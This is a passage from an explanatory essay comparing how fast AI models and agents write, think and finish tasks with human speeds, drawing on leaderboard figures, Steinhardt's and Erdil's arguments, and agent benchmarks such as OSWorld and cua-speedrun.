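| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | November 2026 | 428 | 19,300 |
| Mercury 2.5 | November 2026 | 1,178 | 53,000 |
| Celeris-1 | November 2026 | 1,581 | 71,100 |

The November figures appear to predate Artificial Analysis' decision to include the wait before the first token in its output speed. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, took 7.45 seconds from the first token of its answer to the last. Generating 500 tokens at 67 a second takes that long, so the 67 figure excludes the wait. A fall in a model's published speed between October and December 2026 may therefore reflect only the new definition.

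The leading models of late 2026 write little faster than those of late 2024. Hardware and software have improved a great deal since then, so operators have probably used most of the gains to run more capable models and serve more people at once. Fast models have improved more in quality than in speed. Cerebras was already running a 70-billion-weight model at 2,000 tokens a second two years ago, but no model on sale then matched the abilities of Claude Haiku 5.5 at its speed of 235 tokens a second.

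The fastest models that the leaderboard scored for intelligence tended to score low. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 14 and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 36, compared with 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader at the time. But slower models didn't always score higher. Kimi K3.1 Pro wrote at less than a third of Claude Opus 5.5's rate and scored 13 points lower.

A model's speed also depends on who runs it and when. GPT-6 Astra became 13 tokens a second faster between September and November without a change of name. The differences are larger for open-weight models, which any company may host. AI Prompt Packs' *Cerebras Runs Trillion-Parameter AI Model 7x Faster Than Any GPU Cloud* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 ran at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware, 23 times the industry median, which implies a median of about 43.

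### How many times faster models write

Claude Fable 5's rate converts to words a minute as follows:

- 91 tokens a second × 0.75 words per token ≈ 68 words a second
- 68.25 × 60 ≈ 4,100 words a minute

Three quarters of a word per token is a reasonable figure here, even though newer Claude models split text into smaller pieces, because Artificial Analysis counted every model's output with the same OpenAI tokenizer in its speed tests until November 2026. If the 91 tokens per second had been counted with Fable's own tokenizer, and that tokenizer resembled Claude Opus 4.7's, the rate would be about 3,000 words a minute.

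| Human activity | Words a minute | Speed ratio for Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 150 | 27 |
| Copy-typing | 52 | 79 |
| Composing at a keyboard | 19 | 220 |
| Composing and editing a document by dictation | 7.9 | 520 |
| Translating, averaged over a working day | 5.2 | 790 |

The ratio for copy-typing is a fair comparison when the content is already decided, as when a clerk retypes a scanned form or moves a list of addresses into a new layout. The ratio varies widely with the model and the typist. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 26 times faster than the average typist, and Celeris-1 is about 1,400 times faster. Claude Fable 5 is 34 times faster than someone who types 120 words a minute.

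For a first dra, composing is a better comparison than copying, because the wording is produced during the writing, as it is with a model. The ratio of 220 suits a routine email or a plain summary of notes that the writer already has. It is less reliable for long or difficult texts. It also rests on ordinary computer users in 1999, who typed more slowly than the volunteers of 2018. If people now copy at 52 words a minute and composing still takes 1.3 seconds a word longer than copying, they compose at about 24 words a minute and the ratio falls to about 170.

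The two largest ratios are the least fair comparisons because the human figures include time spent on research, revision and discarded sentences, while the model's figure covers only the time it spends generating output. After a day's work, a translator has a text that a client can use. Claude Fable 5 could write 2,500 words in 37 seconds, but they might contain errors that the translator would have caught, and the model may have spent much longer generating reasoning tokens before it started the text.

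Speaking speed matters mainly for voice systems, where the ratio of 27 has little practical value. A caller wants to hear about 150 words a minute, or just over three tokens a second, and every model in the table can generate text that fast.

Reading speed sets a similar limit for text on a screen. Brysbaert found that people read non-fiction at 238 words a minute, so someone who reads every word of an answer as it appears can use only about five tokens a second. Erdil describes 50 tokens a second as not too far from human reading speed, but it is 2,250 words a minute, more than nine times Brysbaert's figure. A faster model still helps people who want to skim the answer or copy it elsewhere, and agents, which can't run a command until the model has finished writing it.

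## Whether tokens per second measure speed of thought

Tokens per second can be used to compare how fast people and models think only if the token is a unit of thought for both, and it isn't clear that it is. Reasoning models work out their answers by writing tokens, and Claude Opus 5.5 writes 94 a second. One estimate puts human thought at the equivalent of about eight tokens a second. If the token were a shared unit of thought, the model would think eleven times as fast as its user.

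### What a faster mind would be

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "speed superintelligence", which the online wiki entry *Speed superintelligence* paraphrases as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a human brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes the passage. At 10,000 times human speed, an emulation could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, since five hours would be equivalent to nearly six years of human thinking. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

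These multiples have a clear meaning because the emulation has the same thoughts in the same order at either speed, so doubling its speed halves the time for any task that consists only of thinking. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, explains that Bostrom treats better thinking separately from faster thinking. A "quality superintelligence" can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, and it need not be any faster than people at other tasks.

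A language model lacks some of its user's abilities and has others that the user lacks, so someone has to decide what to count before saying how many times faster than the user it thinks.

### Steinhardt's forecast

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt chose to count words. Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, took 380 words a minute as the speed of human thought and converted it at four tokens to every three words:

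- 380 × 4/3 ≈ 500 tokens a minute, or about 8 a second

His colleague Lev McKinney then timed models by asking them to count upwards from 1, and fitted a line to separate the start-up delay from the writing time. In April 2023 GPT-4 produced 493 tokens a minute, almost exactly the human figure, and GPT-3.5-turbo produced 1,641. Counting produces very predictable text, so the same test might overstate the usual speed of a current model that uses speculative decoding.

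Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, with a 50% chance that the figure would fall between 0.5 and 20 times. He expected larger models to be slower and better chips and software to make them faster, but he was very unsure how these effects would balance. He thought going much beyond five times human speed would bring diminishing practical benefits.

He also argued that operators could run a model faster by spreading it over more chips. By his formula, a model can run k² times faster in exchange for a k-fold cut in the chips' total output. With k = 5, a model at five times human speed would reach 125 times human speed, and each token would cost five times as much. By the same formula, a 2.5-fold speed-up would cost about 1.6 times the standard amount per token, well below the sixfold price of Claude Opus 4.6's fast mode.

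The table applies Steinhardt's yardstick to rates from the previous section.

| Model | Date | Tokens a minute | Multiple of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 493 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | April 2023 | 1,641 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | late 2024 | 3,240 | 6.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 1,800 | 3.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | November 2026 | 4,020 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | November 2026 | 5,640 | 11 |
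| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | November 2026 | 14,100 | 28 |
| Celeris-1 | November 2026 | 94,860 | 190 |

Leading models passed his median forecast for 2030 by late 2024 but are still within his range, while a few small or specially served models are far beyond that range. As a forecast of generation rates, his estimate has held up well, though it was a little low.

The human side of the ratio is much less certain. Steinhardt chose 380 words a minute partly because it is close to the rates at which people read (about 300) and can follow sped-up speech (about 400). But those rates measure how fast people take in language, which models do thousands of times faster. For thought itself, he cited Korba (2016), who found that people think in flashes of a few words, at about 380 words a minute, or about 4,200 if the flashes are expanded into the full sentences they stand for. Claude Opus 5.5 writes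 full sentences at about 4,200 words a minute, so by the second figure it thinks no faster than a person.

Steinhardt recognized much of this problem. He noted that models were verbose, so each of their words accomplished less than a word of human thought, but that they also wrote finished text, such as code, which people produce slowly. He advised readers to picture a "sped-up worker" with an unfamiliar set of skills rather than a sped-up human.

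### Fast parts and fast thinkers

An older argument for fast machine minds is based on hardware speed. According to Bostrom's chapter, digital minds could have components ten million times faster than neurons. A neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, while an AI chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second.

Ege Erdil objects in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that nothing useful happens in one tick of a chip's clock. On Nvidia's A100 chip, fetching a number from the nearest store of memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching one from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Producing a token requires so much work in series that the chip ticks 20 million times per token at Erdil's figure of 50 tokens a second. That cancels the ten-million-fold advantage in clock speed.

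Erdil proposed comparing arithmetic operations instead. By a common estimate, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, while a large model of early 2024 needed 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations per token. At the brain's rate, such a model could therefore run at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, far faster than companies served it. Erdil concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

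This goes too far. One commenter replied that the brain estimate describes how much arithmetic a computer would need to imitate the brain's inner workings, while the same unit for a chip describes results that a user can get out of it. Nobody can use their brain's 10¹⁵ operations a second to write 1,000 tokens. Erdil's argument against clock speeds doesn't depend on this estimate, though, and in the discussion he made a narrower claim. He agreed that AIs can think faster than humans, but said any comparison had to include the quality of the thinking. GPT-4 generated tokens more slowly than GPT-3.5, but he thought it fair to call GPT-4 the faster thinker on a hard problem.

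### Calculators, code and chess

Another commenter suggested accounting for quality by comparing times only on tasks that both a model and a person can do. If one of them can't solve a problem, it is neither faster nor slower. By this rule, the commenter put the models of early 2024 at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Erdil answered that the same reasoning makes a calculator a faster thinker than GPT-4. That result is consistent with the rule, since a calculator is faster than GPT-4 at sums but cannot draft a letter at all. However, the example shows that a single number cannot measure speed of thought. Erdil estimates that computers are about 20 times faster than people at producing text and at least ten billion times faster at multiplying whole numbers. The commenter suggested comparing speeds on the harder tasks that both can do, since these are closer to the work people care about.

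To compare how fast models and developers program, we would have to time both until the program works, rather than count the lines they write. One critic used line counts to argue that models already thought much faster than people. At ten tokens a line, 50 tokens a second is 18,000 lines an hour, which the critic put at easily 100 times an average developer's output. But the critic also conceded that the models of early 2024 could write little beyond boilerplate, the routine code that programs share, and simple new programs. Current models can do much more, and at 94 tokens a second the same calculation gives about 34,000 lines an hour. That figure still doesn't show how long a model takes to finish a task, since it could write all those lines without fixing a fault that a developer spends a day finding and fixes with three.

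Chess shows that a machine can also be good but slow. According to Erdil, an engine on an ordinary computer in 1997 needed orders of magnitude more time than the best players to match them. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to play about as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Another commenter doubted that extra time would have been enough, because strong players searched more selectively and gained more from long thinking than engines did. On either account, the engine examined positions far faster than any person but needed much longer to find an equally good move, if it could find one.

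Erdil also suspected that people think machines are always faster because they start paying attention only once a machine is reasonably fast. For example, nobody would announce that a computer could play Go if it needed a year for each move.

### How fast models could become

Future systems could be faster than this. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that the technology of 2025 was far from any physical limit. In a demonstration he cites, a Llama model with 70 billion weights, running on Cerebras hardware at 1,500 tokens a second, finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds. He wouldn't be surprised if enough money and engineering cut that to about 10 milliseconds, the time a virtual-reality headset takes to draw a new image.

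Some of the steps he lists would raise the token rate, such as cooling the chips harder so they can run faster, or building a model's weights directly into a chip. Others would reduce the number of tokens a task needs. Engineers could design a programming language for models to write in, with a vocabulary so large that a whole program takes a handful of tokens. They could also train a model to answer after a few passes instead of writing out a long chain of reasoning. Such a system might finish 100 times sooner even if its tokens per second stayed the same or fell.

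The 10-millisecond figure is a guess at the speed possible if many separate improvements worked together, and the most drastic steps, such as repeatedly halving the model, would probably reduce quality somewhat. Gwern himself doubts that anyone would need complicated programs that quickly. His more general point, which doesn't depend on the figure, is that today's serving speeds reflect what operators find worth paying for, and that no law of nature limits machines to the pace of human thought. Erdil's estimate for 2024 systems is compatible with that.

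### Ten bits a second

If words are a poor unit for thought, information theory offers another. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. Their main example is a fast typist copying a manuscript:

- 120 words a minute = 2 words a second = 10 characters a second
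- 10 characters × about 1 bit per character = 10 bits a second

English carries only about one bit per character because the next letter is usually easy to guess. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and that identifying one of them takes about ten yes-or-no questions.

Very different activities gave similar rates. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded studies it for about 5.5 seconds and takes in 65 bits, or 11.8 a second. The record for memorising binary digits works out at about 5 bits a second. The eyes gather about a billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister note that a single neuron can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person. This evidence from brains supports Erdil's point, because the speed of a brain's parts is as poor a guide to how fast it thinks as a chip's clock speed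 is to how fast a model thinks.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings behind the figure "airtight" for conscious tasks but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Whether to count them is partly a matter of definition. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate includes only differences that change the outcome of the task, so pressing a key harder doesn't raise it.

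The estimates also vary with the method. Zheng and Meister get 13 bits a second for following speech at 160 words a minute, but their table also lists 39 bits a second for speech, from a study of 17 languages, and 28 to 45 for reading. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) treats such figures as accurate to about a factor of ten. That is precise enough for Zheng and Meister, who want to explain a hundred-million-fold gap in information rate between the senses and behaviour, but too imprecise to show whether a model thinks five or fifty times faster than a person.

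Bits have a more basic fault as a measure of speed of thought, because they count only output. At four characters a token, Claude Opus 5.5 produces about 380 bits a second, 38 times the typist's rate, which is just the ratio of their writing speeds. The rate also tends to fall when people think harder. The computer users timed in 1999 would score 2.7 bits a second for copying text and 1.6 for composing it. A chess player who takes ten minutes to choose one of 32 moves produces 5 bits, less than a hundredth of a bit a second. Zheng and Meister's figure is best read as a limit on how quickly a person can turn thought into action.

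### Tokens and difficulty

There is better evidence that the number of tokens a model writes is related to thinking. Michalowski's *The cost of thinking* describes an experiment, published in PNAS, by Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT. They gave people and reasoning models the same problems, of seven types. They timed the people to the millisecond but counted reasoning tokens for the models, because a model's time in seconds depends heavily on the hardware.

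Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. The same was true across types of problem. Arithmetic took people the least time and the models the fewest tokens, and the ARC challenge took the most of both. In ARC, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new case.

A model's token count is a rough guide to how much work a problem takes, but a token isn't necessarily a unit of thought. De Varda points out that the reasoning text often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and suspects that the real computation isn't done in language. Xie and Alanwar review similar evidence that people who have lost most of their language to severe aphasia can still do algebra and reason about what others believe. They also cite models that reason without writing words and, on several tasks,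 beat models that write out their reasoning. Such a model may do much of its thinking without producing tokens.

The correlation also doesn't show how many tokens correspond to a minute of human thought, and the number could differ between models and between types of problem.

### When a token rate is enough

For a model that reasons in text, the time it spends thinking is roughly

thinking time = reasoning tokens needed ÷ tokens per second

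The token rate gives only the second number. That is enough to compare speeds of thought when the first number stays the same, as when a company serves one model at two speeds. Claude Opus 4.6 produced tokens 2.5 times as fast in fast mode, so it also thought 2.5 times as fast. This is the closest match to Bostrom's emulation among current systems, but it compares the model only with itself.

A model that generates more tokens per second can still take longer to solve a problem if it uses more tokens. If one model needs 3,000 tokens at 100 per second, it takes 30 seconds, while a model that needs 500 tokens at 50 per second takes 10.

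A person who solves the same problem in a minute is half as fast as the first model and a sixth as fast as the second. We can calculate these ratios without deciding how much human thought a token represents, because all three times are measured in seconds. But the ratios hold only for that problem, and only if all three answers are right.

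## What fills the time between instruction and result

An agent's completion time includes reading, running tools and waiting as well as writing, and all of these recur at every step. If the steps run one after another, the total is:

completion time = sum over all steps of (input tokens ÷ prefill rate + output tokens ÷ generation rate + tool time + fixed waits)

Output tokens include reasoning tokens. Input tokens include only those the model has to process afresh, because prompt caching lets it reuse its earlier processing of the rest. Fixed waits include network delays and the pauses programmers add to give other software time to finish. An agent that runs several calls in parallel takes less time than the sum of the individual call times.

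We can use this formula to test two premises of the argument that models finish tasks quickly because they read and write quickly. Premise 2 is that reading and writing take up most of a task's time, and premise 3 is that the model writes about as much as the task needs.

### An office task in 28 minutes

In June 2026 Artificial Analysis published times for AA-Briefcase, its test of office work. The agents have to produce things like financial models, board presentations and design mock-ups as part of realistic projects that last several weeks. Claude Fable 5 wrote about 139,000 tokens per task at about 91 tokens a second, and its tools ran for about 3.1 minutes:

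- 139,000 ÷ 91 ≈ 1,530 seconds, or 25.5 minutes of writing
- 25.5 + 3.1 = 28.6 minutes

Artificial Analysis puts the total at about 28.5 minutes. This is a calculation from averages, and nobody clocked the runs from start to finish.

Writing takes up 89% of the total, so most of this agent's time does go on text, as premise 2 requires. But the tools still limit how much faster writing can help:

| Generation rate | Writing (minutes) | Tools (minutes) | Total (minutes) | Times faster |
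|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 tokens a second | 25.5 | 3.1 | 28.6 | 1 |
| 2 times faster | 12.7 | 3.1 | 15.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 times faster | 2.5 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 100 times faster | 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 8.5 |
| Infinitely fast | 0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 9.2 |

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction p of the time goes on one part of a job, and that part becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

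1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

times faster. However large s is, the result can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p), which is about nine when p is 0.89.

The real limit is probably lower, because the June calculation leaves out prefill and the wait at the start of each model call, which add up over many steps. On the same test, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted an average of 55 steps for Claude Opus 4.8 and 76 to 103 for Claude Opus 5, depending on the setting. If Fable took 80 steps and each began with a two-second wait, the job would take 2.7 minutes longer, and infinitely fast writing would make it only 5.4 times faster.

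According to OpenAI's *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets*, the company's earlier flagship models wrote about 65 tokens a second, and it wanted GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a model for its coding agent Codex, to write over 1,000. At that speed, the overhead of the service around the model became the bottleneck. If a step has 500 tokens of output and one second of overhead, writing at 65 tokens a second takes 7.7 seconds, and the overhead is 11.5% of the step. At 1,000 tokens a second, writing takes half a second, and the overhead is two thirds of the step.

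OpenAI sped up multi-step jobs by keeping one connection open throughout and sending only the new material at each step. Its *WebSocket Mode* reports that runs with 20 or more tool calls finished up to about 40% faster.

### How much a model writes to finish a job

Fable's 139,000 tokens are about 77,000 to 104,000 words, depending on its tokenizer, which is enough to fill a novel. A board presentation might contain 4,000 words, so the model would write about 20 to 25 times as many words as the user receives.

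Premise 3 is therefore badly wrong for this kind of work. The extra text isn't all waste, since it can include the code that builds a spreadsheet as well as reasoning and discarded drafts, but all of it takes time to write. Claude Fable 5 writes about 220 times as fast as a person composing at a keyboard. If it has to write 20 times as many words, it finishes the text only about 11 times as fast, not counting the time tools take.

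Models differ a lot in how much they write. Artificial Analysis also reports tokens and writing time for Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work. The rates in the table are tokens divided by writing time, so they are approximate. The last column gives the share of tasks on which the model's work met every requirement.

| Model | Tokens per task | Writing time (minutes) | Tokens a second | Tasks fully passed |
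|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 117,000 | 16.9 | 115 | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 111,000 | 18.5 | 100 | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 179,000 | 22.8 | 131 | 5.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78,000 | 5.0 | 260 | 7.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5 wrote faster than the other two Claude models but took the longest, because it wrote over 50% more. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate in about a quarter of the time by writing less and writing faster. All four models failed most of the tasks, so these times show how long the models took to stop working and are weak evidence of how long a good result would take.

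GPT-5.5 at its xhigh reasoning setting took about 11 minutes per task on AA-Briefcase, half as long as Claude Opus 4.8, and still ranked among the top five models.

Reasoning tokens take time to write, so a model that reasons less nearly always answers a single question sooner. But an agent that reasons less may not finish its task sooner, because it can choose the wrong action and then need several more steps to recover.

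### Working through a screen

The effect of extra steps is easiest to see in computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software through the screen. The agent takes a screenshot, decides what to do, sends a click or keystrokes, and takes another screenshot to see what happened.

Many of these tasks involve hardly any text. To double-space two paragraphs, a person selects them and picks an option from a menu. Premise 2 is false for a task like this, and a model gains nothing from being able to write thousands of words a minute. It may lose time, because it has to write out decisions that a person makes at a glance.

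*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced what became a standard test for these agents. The test has 369 tasks in real desktop software, such as editing a spreadsheet, changing a browser setting or moving information from one program to another. A script checks the computer's final state to determine whether the agent succeeded.

In 2025 agents were far slower than people at such tasks. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) report that an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs. They estimate that this should take a person with basic computer skills under 30 seconds, which gives a speed ratio of about 0.04. They also timed two leading open-source agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 OSWorld tasks. Agent S2 took over 40 minutes to set up a user account with access to a single folder, and GTA1 took almost twice as long.

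Hardly any of the time went on operating the computer:

| Activity | Agent S2 | GTA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the next action | 53% | 75% |
| Reflecting on the last action | 34% | not used |
| Judging between possible plans | not used | 23% |
| Finding the right place on the screen | 4% | 2% |
| Looking up earlier experience | 3% | not used |
| Taking screenshots and carrying out actions | 3% | 1% |

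Planning, reflection and judging all required calls to a large model. GTA1 used the model to generate several plans at every step, then called it again to choose one. Agent S2 made one plan, acted on it, and called the model again to check whether the action had worked.

Prefill took most of the time in these calls, because the agents sent the model the screenshots and notes from all their earlier steps. As this history grew, later steps could take three times as long as early ones. If each of n steps adds h tokens to the history, and the model rereads all of it every time, the total input is

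h + 2h + … + nh = h × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the model rereads the whole context every time, 50 steps require about 2.55 million input tokens and 25 steps require 0.65 million. Halving the number of steps therefore cuts the reading by about three quarters, though prompt caching weakens this effect considerably.

The agents took many unnecessary steps. Abhyankar and colleagues worked out by hand the shortest sequence of actions for each OSWorld task and compared it with the records of 16 agents. Even the best agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than needed. Sometimes an agent knew what to click but misjudged where it was on the screen, which could add as many as 30 steps to a single task.

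Some developers accepted longer times in exchange for better results. *Agent Alpha* (2026) compares two agents that both use GPT-5 mini. Agent S3 scored 54.3% on OSWorld and took 313 seconds per task. Agent Alpha, which explores several possible courses of action before settling on one, scored 64.3% but took 1,117 seconds per task, about 3.6 times as long.

### Ninety seconds a task

The best agents are now much faster. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 combinations of model, reasoning setting and agent software in September 2026, using the same 50 OSWorld tasks and identical virtual machines. The clock started when the agent received the instruction and stopped when it finished or reached its limit, so the times include failed attempts.

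GPT-6 Astra, on its low reasoning setting, scored 90.8% and took 89.5 seconds per task, averaged over five runs. The score includes partial credit, and Astra fully completed about 87% of the tasks. Its time divides as follows:

- 75.7 seconds for model calls and the agent's own processing
- 12.7 seconds for carrying out actions and returning screenshots
- 1.1 seconds for pauses that the agent requested

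Astra wrote 1,579 tokens per task, which would take 29 seconds at 54 tokens a second, its measured rate in September on a higher setting. The other 46 seconds or so of agent time was presumably spent on prefill, network delays and the software that runs the agent. If so, writing instantly would cut the task from 90 seconds to about 60, making it 1.5 times faster. The same change would make Fable's office tasks about nine times faster.

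Three of the agents wrote almost the same number of tokens but took very different amounts of time. In the table, a step can include several actions that the agent sends together.

| Agent (low reasoning) | Tokens per task | Steps | Time (seconds) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,579 | 5.9 | 90 | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,564 | 16.6 | 127 | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1,598 | 39.5 | 492 | 33.6% |

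The models differ in other ways, so steps may not explain the whole difference. But a single model also finished faster when it took fewer steps. When Aggarwal and colleagues raised Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium reasoning, its time per task fell from 492 seconds to 268 and its score rose to 57.6%. It wrote more than twice as many tokens but needed 32.5 calls per task instead of 56. That works out to between eight and nine seconds per call at both settings, so nearly all the saving came from fewer calls.

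On the low setting, the model kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter text in a spreadsheet with key combinations instead of typing it. Raising the setting again, from medium to high, added 69 seconds and only two points.

More reasoning doesn't help if the model already makes few mistakes. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% on both low and medium reasoning, but took 127 seconds on low and 250 on medium. More reasoning did help on *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a newer benchmark of long tasks such as filing an expenses claim from receipts, bank records and emails. The same model scored 35.3% in 23 minutes on low and 59.9% in 34 minutes on medium. On high, it took 51 minutes and scored almost the same as on medium.

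These averages include failed attempts, which may end early or run long. To remove this effect, Aggarwal and colleagues looked at five of the long tasks that Gemini 3.8 Flash completed on all three settings. It took about 22 minutes per task on low, 23 on medium and 50 on high. Extra reasoning therefore saved no time on tasks the model could already do, but it helped the model complete tasks it would otherwise have failed.

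### Doing more with each step

An agent can also save steps by *batching*, which means sending several actions at once without looking at the screen between them. To fill in a form, it might click a field, type a name, press Tab and type an address, all from one screenshot.

When Aggarwal and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra take a new screenshot after every action, its score on the xhigh setting stayed at 91.6%, but its time rose from 127 seconds to 183. The number of actions fell from 19.9 to 16.5, while the number of steps rose from 7.1 to 16.5.

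Batching works only if the agent can predict what the screen will look like after each action. Kimi K3 saved time with it on the low and maximum reasoning settings, but on the high setting it took 358 seconds with batching and 305 without.

A good plan can save more time than batching alone. In one OSWorld task, the agent has to tidy a column of film titles. In one run, Astra got full marks by entering formulas row by row, which took seven steps and 97 seconds. In another, it got full marks in two steps and 40 seconds by filling the whole column with a single formula and saving the file.

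Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that fast agents write fewer tokens and don't necessarily write them faster. Their clearest example is Kimi K3, which on its maximum setting matched Astra's 89.6% on high but took 4.4 times as long. It used fewer than twice as many steps but wrote 6.6 times as many tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 is a weaker example. On high, it took 141 seconds to match the score that Astra reached on medium in 90 seconds. It wrote 3.5 times as many tokens, but it also took 20 steps to Astra's six, so the extra tokens can't explain all of the extra time.

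The software that connects a model to the computer also affects how long the same model takes. On its high setting, GPT-5.6 Luna took 161 seconds per task when the agent called it directly and 325 seconds through Codex, and the direct calls gave slightly better results. On its low setting, it again took about twice as long through Codex, but its score rose from 61.8% to 75.6%.

### When a faster screen slows the agent down

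An agent operating a computer spends much of its time waiting through deliberate pauses. In the standard OSWorld software, about 2.5 seconds pass between sending a click and receiving the next screenshot, and two of those seconds are a fixed pause that lets menus open and pages load.

The pauses add up on long tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* used a three-second pause after each action. Claude Opus 4.7, sending one action at a time, averaged 318 actions per task, so these pauses alone took about 16 minutes per task. The agents also issued their own wait commands, which made up 13.9% of all their actions.

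Aggarwal and colleagues built a version without the fixed pause, in which the screenshot arrives within 2 to 28 milliseconds. They expected that this might speed the agent up, but GPT-6 Astra became slower:

| | Standard | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out actions and returning screenshots | 12.7 s | 0.3 s |
| Pauses requested by the agent | 1.1 s | 4.7 s |
| Model calls and agent processing | 75.7 s | 93.9 s |
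| Total | 89.5 s | 99.0 s |
| Steps | 5.9 | 8.2 |

The screenshots now often arrived before the software had responded. In one case Astra opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot taken before the window appeared, and asked for another, which came 5.8 seconds later. This extra round of the loop took longer than the two seconds the agent had saved by not waiting. A pause of a tenth of a second would have been enough for the window to appear.

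Both versions scored about the same. Each total is an average of five runs that varied by only a few seconds, so the slowdown is unlikely to be chance. It may not last, since Aggarwal and colleagues attribute it to current models not being trained to work at different screen speeds. A model that learned to request short pauses could keep most of the 12 seconds.

### How these times compare with a person's

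To get human times for the original benchmark, Xie and colleagues asked computer science students to do the tasks. The students had basic computer skills but had never seen the tasks or the software before. Their median time was 112 seconds, and they got 72% of the tasks right. Astra's 90 seconds would make it about 1.25 times as fast, but the two figures aren't measured in the same way:

- The human figure is a median and Astra's is a mean. Some tasks took the students 900 seconds or more, so their mean was probably well above 112 seconds. This makes Astra's advantage look smaller than it is.
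- The students did all 369 tasks. Astra did 50, which Aggarwal and colleagues drew from the 295 that don't depend on live websites. They chose the 50 to reproduce agents' scores on the larger set, so the tasks may be quicker or slower than average for people.
- Someone who used the software every day would probably have been faster than the students.

The best agents are therefore no longer clearly slower than a newcomer on short tasks, and they may be much faster. We can't tell from these figures whether they are faster than an experienced user. Most of the other agents in the test were still slower than the students' median, even though the benchmark gave them the advantage of a fast connection and no interruptions.

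Agents have a bigger lead on longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* gives a median human time of about 1.6 hours. On 52 of its tasks, Aggarwal and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra took 15 minutes on its high setting and scored 75.0%, which would make it about six times as fast as a person. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports roughly 40 minutes for a score of 72.6%, which would make the model only 2.4 times as fast. OpenAI simulated the time instead of measuring it, and may have used different tasks or settings.

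Both ratios probably make the agent look faster than it is, because a score of 75% with partial credit means that much of the work was unfinished. Astra earned full marks at all four reasoning settings on only 13 of the 52 tasks. On those 13, it took between 13 and 19 minutes.

### Redesigning the loop

Real screens often change without waiting for the agent, so a slow agent can fail even when it makes the right choice. Chen and Wang (2026) studied this in *One Step, Four Clocks*, using five small tasks on changing screens. In one task, a notification disappears after four seconds. An agent using Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, took 5.3 seconds to respond. It clicked the notification every time when the researchers froze the screen, but never when they let it keep changing.

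In another task, the agent has to click a balloon that drifts across the screen. If the balloon moves at four pixels a second, a click aimed at its original position misses. Asking the model again doesn't help, because the balloon keeps moving during the second call, which can add up to 6.1 seconds. Chen and Wang let the model decide what to click and had a simple program correct the position just before the click. The correction takes about a thousandth of a second and raised the success rate from 0% to 100%.

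They also redesigned the rest of the loop around a controller, Chronotope, that keeps a compact record of past events instead of a full history. It makes no separate model calls for reflection or for finding positions on the screen, and it keeps more of the processing on the graphics chip. Compared with Agent S3 running the same 27-billion-weight model, Chronotope cut the median response time by 85.5% and used up to 87.5% fewer tokens. When the agent had eight seconds to respond, Chronotope succeeded every time and Agent S3 never did.

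A faster model would have had to speed up the entire response 6.9-fold to save as much time. However, the tasks were tiny, and Chen and Wang wrote separate correction rules for each kind of task. An agent filing an expenses claim would face many situations that no such rule covers, and it might need some of the reflection that Chronotope leaves out. The result shows how much time an inefficient loop can waste, but longer jobs may gain less.

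Website developers can save even more time by letting agents avoid the screen. *Building the Web for Agents* (Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes VOIX, a system in which a web page lists its actions in a form that a model can read. To rotate a shape in a drawing program, the agent calls the page's rotation tool with the angle, instead of finding and dragging a handle.

| Task | VOIX | Comet | BrowserGym |
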